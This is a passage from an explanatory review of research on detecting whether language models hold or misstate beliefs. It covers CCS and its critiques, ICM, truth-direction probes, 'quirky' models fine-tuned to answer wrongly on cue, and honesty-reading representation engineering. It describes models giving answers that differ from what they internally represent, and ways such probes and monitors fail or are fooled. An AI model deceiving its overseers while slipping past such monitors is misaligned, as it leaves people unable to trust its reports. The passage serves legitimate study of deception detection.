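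They also described a way to tell which group is true and which is false without labelled examples, at least in principle. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group containing the joined statement is therefore the false one. The method requires a model that handles "and" reliably.

### What the 2022 experiments found

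Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered film and product reviews, topic classification, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, asking the model directly and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers also used a calibrated version that shifts the threshold until half the predictions fall on each side. This suits their datasets, which had equal numbers of both answers. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

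| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 62.8% |
| Calibrated zero-shot prompting | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

CCS, which uses no labels, beat the models' own calibrated answers by four points on average, but the advantage varied by model. On T5, CCS scored 71.5% against 58.8% for calibrated prompting, while on RoBERTa it scored about two points lower. Without T5, the average advantage shrinks to just under two points. CCS was also less sensitive to how the question was worded, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points against 6.1. The labelled probe scored much higher than CCS, which shows that the activations held a good deal of information about the answers that CCS did not recover.

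A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others with different questions. Training on Amazon product reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across the datasets, slightly higher than the average from training and testing on the same dataset, so the probe is unlikely to have just learned a quirk of one dataset. In another test, using a version of the model DeBERTa whose outputs were not very informative, CCS classified reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% from the outputs. The activations evidently contained information that was hard to get from the output.

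In the experiment closest to lie detection, Burns and colleagues began each question with a misleading prefix of absurd answers, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. They hoped the model would imitate the prefix and answer wrongly even when its activations held the right answer. The prefix barely affected most of the models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. On the same questions, CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

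Two details weaken the apparent evidence that UnifiedQA knew more than its answers showed. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the format was unfamiliar. The result also depended on which activations the probe used. UnifiedQA has an encoder that processes the question and a decoder that writes the answer. The probe remained accurate on the encoder's activations, but on the decoder's its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much like the output's. Probing early in the computation was useful because it recovered answers that the output lost, but these results don't show that UnifiedQA was lying.

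Burns and colleagues knew of no suitable way to test CCS on models that lie, so they did not. They suggested that it might one day expose agents that learn to deceive each other in the board game Diplomacy. They also pointed out that the method can work only if the model can judge whether a text is true and does so while processing it.

### Any yes-no feature can satisfy the loss

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the method's consistency rule does not uniquely identify truth, or even exclude many alternatives.

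Take any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that gives p+ = h and p− = 1 − h. Its losses are

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0

The second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always zero. The total loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's "Yes" score is h. A probe that counts letters therefore gets the same loss as a perfect probe for truth.

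Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the values in between. Any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers by replacing p+ with 1 − p+ and p− with 1 − p− wherever it disagrees with the chosen answer. For the question about cats, this changes 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8. The "Yes" score falls from 0.85 to 0.15, but the consistency loss is still 0.01.

The original confidence loss does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it is lower when one of the numbers is near 0 but not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and corrected it by using the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−. With that correction, the confidence loss is 0.01 and the total is 0.02 both before and after the switch. The probe can therefore switch to any set of answers without changing its loss.

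The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can detect only what the activations represent along some direction, and a language model probably has no convenient direction for having an even number of letters. CCS could still find truth in practice if truth happens to be what training finds most easily. But that success would come from the models and the data, and would have little to do with the consistency rule, which was the original reason to trust the method.

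### Banana, Shed and Alice

Results from a much simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), support this suspicion. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Burns and colleagues had applied it to the difference between the two normalised vectors of each pair, then classified questions by which side of zero they fell on along that direction. PCA involves no probabilities and no rule about negation, yet it averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. Most of the accuracy seemed to come from the contrast pairs, and once these were built, almost any method would find whatever feature varied most within them.

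To test this, they added an irrelevant feature to film reviews. The task was to classify each review as positive or negative, and the main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. CCS, PCA and a standard clustering method all did well with ordinary prompts. The researchers then ended both texts of each contrast pair with the same random word, "Banana" for half the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and clustering now sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still worked, so the information about the reviews had not disappeared.

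A CCS probe that only detected "Banana" would have a high consistency loss, because the word appears in both texts of a pair and the probe would give both the same number. To keep the loss low, the probe has to combine the added word with the answer. For example, it could give a high number to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low number to the other two combinations. The model's activations must therefore represent a combination like this, and in this experiment it was more prominent than the sentiment of the review.

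Real data won't have the word "banana" inserted at random, so a second experiment used something more plausible. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review itself. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the answer repeated the word Alice had used, which fits the results as well as the probes having found Alice's beliefs. A lie detector built on these probes would be wrong under either explanation.

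The effect was weaker in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, where Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the methods clearly picked it up. In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice opposes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company, but it never gave her opinion of the text in question. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing relatively well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, so whether a probe gave Alice's answer or the correct one depended on chance.

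Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 probes from each experiment, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the probe with the lowest loss out of ten. Selecting this way would reduce the spread in results, but it would help identify truth only if probes for truth tend to have lower losses than probes for other things. The theorems give no reason to expect that.

They also tried three ordinary prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Telling Chinchilla to take each question literally and avoid popular myths made the unsupervised methods more accurate, whether or not the instructions were addressed to an imaginary professor. If a probe detects what the model knows, an instruction like this shouldn't matter much. Someone using these methods on questions without known answers also couldn't tell which prompt was best.

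### Whether the most prominent feature could still be knowledge

Even if these methods only find the most prominent feature, that feature might still be knowledge, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the 2022 results suggest that it is. With ordinary prompts, the direction that CCS found usually matched the correct answers and carried over between unrelated tasks, and in some cases a single contrast pair was enough to find it. The experiments with Alice are also a little unfair, because telling the model that everyone copies her makes her opinion the natural answer to expect.

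I think this defence is weaker for lie detection than for answering questions. A lie detector matters most when something other than the truth is prominent, such as the answer the user hopes to hear. A method that works only when truth is the most prominent feature is likely to fail in those cases.

Burns had offered a different defence, which Farquhar and colleagues discuss. A model may contain several features that behave like truth, but if there are only a few, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few. Features that track what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet. These beliefs follow the rules of logic about as well as the model's own, so adding more rules would not exclude them. Such features are similar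 to ARC's human simulator. Nobody in this exchange had counted them, and later experiments on role-play examined how prominent they are compared with truth.

Researchers continue to build on CCS. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) proposes measures of how robust a model's latent knowledge is, and treats the output of a CCS probe as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true. The 2023 theorems show that a low loss is not evidence for that interpretation, so it needs separate support.

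### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the problem in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* by requiring more than consistency. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and Burns was a co-author. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has the model label a dataset and then fine-tunes it (trains it further) on those labels. ICM uses the model's output probabilities and not its activations, so it can improve the model's answers but can't by itself compare a statement with a belief. Like CCS, it is built on the hope that the model already has the concept and doesn't need to be taught it.

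ICM searches for labels that predict each other. For each example, the model sees all the other examples with their labels and estimates how probable this example's label is. The score for a whole set of labels is

score = α × (sum of the logarithms of these probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets how much the first part counts. What counts as a contradiction is simple: two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct, for example.

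Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims about which of two things is more harmless. Claim 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and claim 2 is the reverse. Claim 3 is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and claim 4 is the reverse. The probabilities below are made up, and α is 1.

| Claims labelled "true" | Probability of each label | Sum of logarithms | Contradictions | Score |
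|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
| All four | 0.99 | −0.04 | 2 | −2.04 |

Labelling claims 1 and 4 true scores worst because the examples follow no common idea, so the model can't predict one label from the others. Labelling everything true makes each label very easy to predict, but the contradictions lower the score. Labelling claims 1 and 3 true is coherent but backwards. It scores lower than the correct labelling because the model has learned from its training text how people use "harmless" and "true". This is an advantage over CCS, which doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one.

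Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. Each time, it gives an example the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and recalculates the score. It keeps changes that raise the score. To recover from early mistakes, it also occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search continues.

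Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and tested them on three tasks: checking solutions to school maths problems, recognising correct answers in TruthfulQA, and judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless.

| Task | CCS probe | ICM | Fine-tuning on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
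| Helpful and harmless replies | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The reference labels for the first two tasks are the correct answers. For the third, they come from ordinary human annotators, and ICM did better than training on those labels. The gap between ICM and CCS is large, but the comparison is uneven because ICM fine-tunes the model while CCS only fits a linear probe.

ICM's labels gave better results than labels with the same number of errors placed at random. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better match the model's own concept of a correct answer. If they are right, even the errors in ICM's labels are some evidence of what the model treats as true.

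One experiment resembles ELK because the model did better than the human labellers. The task was to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, where the other was by a woman. Human labellers were right 60% of the time, while the model reached about 80%, both with ICM and with correct labels. The researchers could measure this only because the bloggers had reported their own gender, and the hard version of ELK has no such answers to check against.

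They also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores replies during training, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier summary of the project by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reported that with the smaller Haiku 3.5, the assistant trained without human labels outperformed the one trained with them.

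ICM fails when the concept isn't salient, meaning that nothing in particular prompts the model to use it. Wen and colleagues showed this with poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. This is expected, since the instruction didn't mention the sun, but it shows that ICM finds the concept that is most salient to the model. Labels that record what most people believe could also predict each other well, and they contain no obvious contradictions. If a model associates "true" with what people would say is true, ICM cannot correct this.

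### Tests in 2026

Part of ICM's success can be achieved without its elaborate search. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with simpler methods. In one of these, bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, sees them with its own labels, labels the examples again, and repeats. According to Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, bootstrapping produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation.

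Canavan and colleagues then asked whether the usual benchmarks make such methods look better than they are. They tested bootstrapping, CCS, PCA and several other methods, though not ICM, on Llama 3.1 models. They also tested "easy-to-hard" probes, which are trained on labelled examples of a simple task in the hope that they will work on a harder one.

Their first set of tests repeated the problem with Alice in more realistic forms. The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. When the prompt added that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points. Most lost less than five points when the prompt had extra punctuation, and less than two when its tense changed. This fits the idea that the most prominent distractions reduce performance most.

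The methods did worse in a test with politicians' statements. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exceptions combined many PCA directions. Without an answer key, a researcher would see confident labels and no sign that they reflected political leaning.

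The surrounding text can also change what a direction means. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), CCS usually classified answers better than chance when nothing came before the question. After a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance on questions relevant to that conversation, which means it tended to put true answers on the side it had previously used for false ones. If this is common, it would be risky to calibrate a probe once and then use it to monitor a chatbot.

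Some questions also have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, hoping to see extreme scores for the maths and middling scores for the politics. Some methods did well on the maths, with an AUROC above 0.8. But the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation in every method's scores, so the scores for value judgements were nearly as extreme. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture is artificial. Still, a detector that gives similarly extreme scores to maths and value judgements would need another way to identify questions on which the model has no belief.

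Finally, real data may be badly unbalanced. If every question in the earlier table were like the one about cats, with "Yes" as the right answer, the average of the "Yes" texts would be 5.5. Subtracting it would leave zero, so normalisation would remove the information about truth along with the effect of the word "Yes". CCS and PCA did get worse when all the maths solutions in the training set were correct. Canavan and colleagues could not explain why the two methods did as well as usual, or better, when all the solutions were incorrect.

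The more practical version of this test used sequences of computer commands, some malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on those examples had an AUROC above 0.75. An easy-to-hard probe, trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on the larger Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

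## 2023–2024: Finding a direction for truth with labelled examples

The easy-to-hard probes in those tests learned from statements that researchers had already labelled true or false. People can only label what they can check, which is the problem Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid. But labels let researchers choose which property the probe detects, instead of getting whichever one is most prominent. In 2023 several groups trained probes on simple labelled facts, then tested them on other subjects and other kinds of sentence.

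### Six thousand statements and a small classifier

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses an example to give a reason to expect a language model to represent truth. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that this is an old misconception, while a text that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well has to distinguish the true sentence from the false one.

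To look for this distinction, Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six subjects. For five of them, they took facts from reference tables ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false versions by swapping in a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth, general science, ChatGPT wrote facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. Azaria and Mitchell ran each statement through a model, saved the activations at the last word, and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether the statement was labelled true or false. This classifier had three hidden layers, so it could pick up more complicated patterns than a linear probe. They always trained it on five subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

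The classifier's average accuracy at the best layer was 71% on OPT-6.7B and 83% on Llama 2 7B. On Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 92% for statements about cities to 69% for those about chemical elements, perhaps because the model had seen less text about elements. Asking OPT directly whether statements were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. The classifier also measured more than how likely a sentence is. OPT assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people write it more often, but the classifier scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

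Despite the paper's title, none of this involved lying. Most of the statements came from the researchers. A further test used 245 sentences that OPT had written, but the false ones were probably ordinary mistakes. Accuracy on these sentences was at most 64%, or 71% after adjusting the threshold. GPT-4 judged the same sentences with 84% accuracy by answering a prompt.

### What happens when a sentence contains "not"

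Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got similar results on the original statements. They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the accuracies at layer 56 of 60:

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after broader training |
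|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Companies | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

The broader training included the original version of every negated test statement, as well as negated statements on the other subject. Even then, the classifier did only a little better than guessing.

A score below 50% means the classifier was often wrong in a systematic way. If it had ignored the word "not", it would have given each negated fact the same verdict as the original and scored about 18%. Its actual score of 37.3% suggests that its errors were less consistent than that. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training statements but not in general. As part of a wider argument about belief in language models, they also gave conceptual reasons to doubt that more labels would solve this.

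### Two formulas for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to the question with cleaner data and linear probes. They compared two ways of choosing a probe's weights. In logistic regression, the probability that a statement with activation vector x is true is

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the linear probe described earlier, with w · x as the weighted sum and b as the constant. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average loss, which is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. For a true statement, the loss is 0.31 when p = 0.73 and 2.12 when p = 0.12.

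The alternative, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, is the simpler method described earlier, which subtracts the average false vector, μ⁻, from the average true one, μ⁺:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p = σ(θ · x).

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how the results can differ. Suppose the model adds (1, 0) to a statement's vector if the statement is true and subtracts it if the statement is false. It also represents a city's fame by adding (2, 2) for a famous city and subtracting it for an obscure one. The last two columns give the weighted sums, and a positive sum means "true".

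| Statement | Vector | Logistic regression, w = (1, −1) | Mass-mean, θ = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, famous city | (3, 2) | 1 | 6 |
| True, obscure city | (−1, −2) | 1 | −2 |
| False, famous city | (1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| False, obscure city | (−3, −2) | −1 | −6 |

Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1) because fame cancels out along it, leaving the widest gap between true and false statements. This direction classifies all four statements correctly, while the mass-mean probe gets two wrong. But the mass-mean probe's direction is exactly the direction in which the model stores truth.

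When the test statements resemble the training statements, a correction can fix the mass-mean probe's errors:

p = σ(θ · Σ⁻¹x)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how the vectors vary within the true and false groups. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions with a lot of this within-group variation. If each number in the example also varied at random with a variance of 1, Σ would have the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The weights would then be about (1.1, −0.9), which sort all four statements correctly.

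The choice of direction matters more when a researcher wants to change what the model represents. Adding (2, 0) to the false statement about a famous city turns (1, 2) into (3, 2), the vector of the true statement about a famous city. The equivalent step along the logistic regression direction is (1, −1), which gives (2, 1). That vector has the truth component of a true statement but only half the original fame component.

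### Transfer to new subjects

Marks and Tegmark first looked for where a model stores information about a whole statement. They ran Llama 2 on a true statement, "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and on a false one with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". Then they copied activations from the true run into the false run, one position and layer at a time, and measured how much each copy pushed the model towards labelling the false statement "TRUE". Some of the influential activations were over the statement's last word and full stop, so they trained their probes there.

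The statements covered cities, Spanish vocabulary and comparisons of numbers, and included negations and combinations using "and" or "or". On the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified the statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy. The two sets of statements share almost no words, so this is good evidence that the probes found something fairly general. Probes on the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, transferred less well.

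To check whether the probes were just separating likely text from unlikely text, Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual passages that ended with either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where true statements are also the probable ones, but worse than chance on some other sets. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. Probes trained on truth labels did not depend on plausibility in this way.

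### Making a model treat false statements as true

To test whether the model uses what the probes detect, Marks and Tegmark changed its activations along the probes' directions and checked whether its answers changed. The prompt contained two Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a third for the model to label. They added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE".

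Suppose this difference is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the intervention raises it to 0.42 for false statements. That is a rise of 1.02 out of the 1.2 gap between false and true statements, so the effect is 0.85. An effect of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

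| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and their negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

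In the smaller model, the mass-mean direction had much more effect than the other two, even though all three methods classified these translations about equally well. The probes had learned from sentences about cities but were tested on Spanish vocabulary, so the model seems to use a shared representation to label both.

The last row complicates this interpretation, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, also had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish translations, but they could not fully explain the result. They also used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish truth from common belief. A probe for common belief would be close to ARC's human simulator.

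### Separating truth from negation

Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements did not always separate in the same direction. In early layers of the 13B model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and lined up in layers after that. They considered the possibility that the early layers represent how closely two words are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. A close association goes with a true statement in "Beijing is in China" but with a false one in "Beijing is not in China".

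Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this observation into a model with two directions. They approximate the activation vector of a statement as

average for the topic + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. Ordinary least squares finds the two vectors that fit the data best.

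To see how this produces the negation failure, suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 1.5) and the topic average is zero. A mass-mean probe trained only on the two affirmative statements has weights (2, 3), while one trained on all four statements has weights (2, 0).

| Statement | Vector | Affirmative training only | Both kinds in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | (1, 1.5) | 6.5 | 2 |
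| "Paris is in Spain" (false) | (−1, −1.5) | −6.5 | −2 |
| "Paris is not in Spain" (true) | (1, −1.5) | −2.5 | 2 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | (−1, 1.5) | 2.5 | −2 |

The probe trained only on affirmative statements separates the true and false statements in its training data by a wide margin, but it labels both negated statements incorrectly. Adding negated statements to the training data cancels out t_P and leaves the general truth direction.

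On Llama 3 8B, the general direction t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated sentences combined. The other direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative sentences and close to 0 on negated ones, as the equation predicts. t_G also worked on German translations and on sentences with "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models.

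Their detector measures each statement along two directions, a general truth direction and one that separates affirmative from negated sentences, because the two kinds of sentence need slightly different thresholds. It classified statements on new topics with 93.9% accuracy, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same data (94.6%). In a small trial on a model's own lies in role-play, it reached 94%, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

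The activations also contain information related to truth outside these two directions. After removing both directions, Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction they used failed on other topics. A probe trained on a single subject can therefore rely on features that correlate with truth only in that subject. Bürger and colleagues found at least two dimensions of truth, and they caution that other kinds of sentence may reveal more.

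### Models trained to give wrong answers on cue

In all these experiments, researchers compared the probes' outputs with the facts. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) needs a probe that stays accurate when the model's answer is wrong. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created such cases by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 sets of yes-no questions, which gave 96 fine-tuned models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic error when it contained "Bob".

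In one set, Bob confuses north with east, so he places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it is east of Greenwich. A model trained this way should label "Sydney is in the Northern Hemisphere" as true when the prompt mentions Bob and false when it mentions Alice. In another set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same. A probe could learn to predict either one, and the prompts with Bob show which it learned. To score the probes, the researchers measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each one recovered:

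share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The same method recovered about three quarters of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The share ranged from 40% on a set of science questions to 92% on the hemisphere questions. This range excludes two sets where the floor and ceiling were too close to give a reliable figure.

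These results depended on the layer. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best probe when tested on data similar to the training data. This rule doesn't require knowing the right answers to Bob's questions.

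CCS recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test when it trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it trained on all the questions, including those from Bob's prompts. CCS was attractive mainly because it could use questions nobody can answer, but here those questions made it worse. Its one advantage over the supervised probes was that it rarely switched to copying the model's output.

The experiment also tested ARC's other idea, anomaly detection. Mallen and colleagues recorded the usual pattern of probe scores on Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts that departed from it. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, without using any examples of untruthful answers.

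The quirky models are strong evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a different one. But Alice is always right, so a probe for "what Alice would say" would score as well as a probe for truth. Fine-tuning on Alice's correct answers may also have strengthened the representation that the probes later found. Probes could have more trouble finding the correct answer in a model whose training never rewarded it.

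### Why a probe and an answer may disagree

A model's answers can differ from a probe's even if the model wasn't trained to be quirky. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a model that begins a sentence with "Pluto is the smallest", a natural start because Pluto used to count as the smallest planet. The model then has to finish the sentence, and GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. The model generated "smallest" before the rest of the sentence existed, whereas a classifier applied to the activations at the end can use the whole sentence.

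*Cognitive Dissonance*, a 2023 study by Kevin Liu and colleagues, examined such disagreements more systematically. According to a summary in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), the study documented three kinds of disagreement and found that probes are often better calibrated when the model's output is uncertain. A probe is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the statements it scores at 0.6 are true.

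A probe can be more accurate than a model's output because it is better calibrated, even if the model is hiding nothing. Suppose the output gives a true statement a probability of 0.48 and the probe gives it 0.56. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe is right and the output is wrong, but both are close to undecided, so the difference doesn't show that the model knew the answer and said otherwise. To show that a model is lying, a probe has to indicate with some confidence that the model believes its own statement is false.

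### How general the truth direction is

The evidence now supports a truth direction for simple facts in a model's middle and later layers, but it does not support the claim that one direction works across all layers, tasks and prompts. Poulis and colleagues tested every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on statements ranging from "The city of Paris is in France" to counting problems and arithmetic.

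On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. At layer 7, Bürger's polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the computation. This fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in Llama 2. But depth can't fully explain the negation failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers did poorly on negated statements at all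 three late layers they tested, including the last.

Harder tasks were a bigger problem. In one, the model had to check statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this task had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version reached only 0.57. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic stayed below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could answer these questions, so it isn't clear how much the low scores reflect the truth directions and how much they reflect the models' ability. If a model can't do the sum, it may have no belief for a probe to find. In the counting task, however, the 0.82 shows that the model's activations contained some of the information and that the probe trained on two cities missed it.

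The truth direction also depends on how the prompt is worded. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement produced a direction almost at right angles to the one for the statement alone. Yet adding the question helped some probes transfer between tasks. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic separated true from false city statements perfectly with the question, compared with an AUROC of 0.96 without it. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues, in which probes trained on a single task failed on others but generalised better after training on more than 40 datasets.

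Another criticism is that a probe with only two labels, true and false, must assign one to every statement, even if the model has no belief about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods make three flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes.

Adding a premise before a statement can also change a probe's score for it, as in a 2025 study by Schouten and colleagues that Poulis and colleagues describe. Sometimes the change is correct, because a premise can be evidence. If the premise is that someone has emptied the vault, a model should become less confident that the diamond is still there. But the long conversations described earlier could reverse which side of a direction held the true answers. When a probe's score changes partway through a conversation, the score alone doesn't show whether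 the model has changed its view or the direction has changed its meaning.

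## 2023: Reading and changing honesty inside a model

A truth probe scores a statement, and a researcher then has to work out whether the model was lying. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for honesty more directly, by searching for a direction in activation space that separates a model acting honestly from the same model acting dishonestly.

Zou and colleagues call the general approach representation engineering. It involves studying the patterns of activation that correspond to high-level concepts, instead of tracing individual neurons and the connections between them. "Reading" means finding such a pattern, and "control" means changing it. They also applied the approach to morality, emotion and power-seeking, but honesty was their main worked example.

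### Extracting a direction for honesty

The method starts with true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". The researchers put each statement into two chats as the model's reply, so the model writes nothing itself. The user asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one chat, and a dishonest person in the other.

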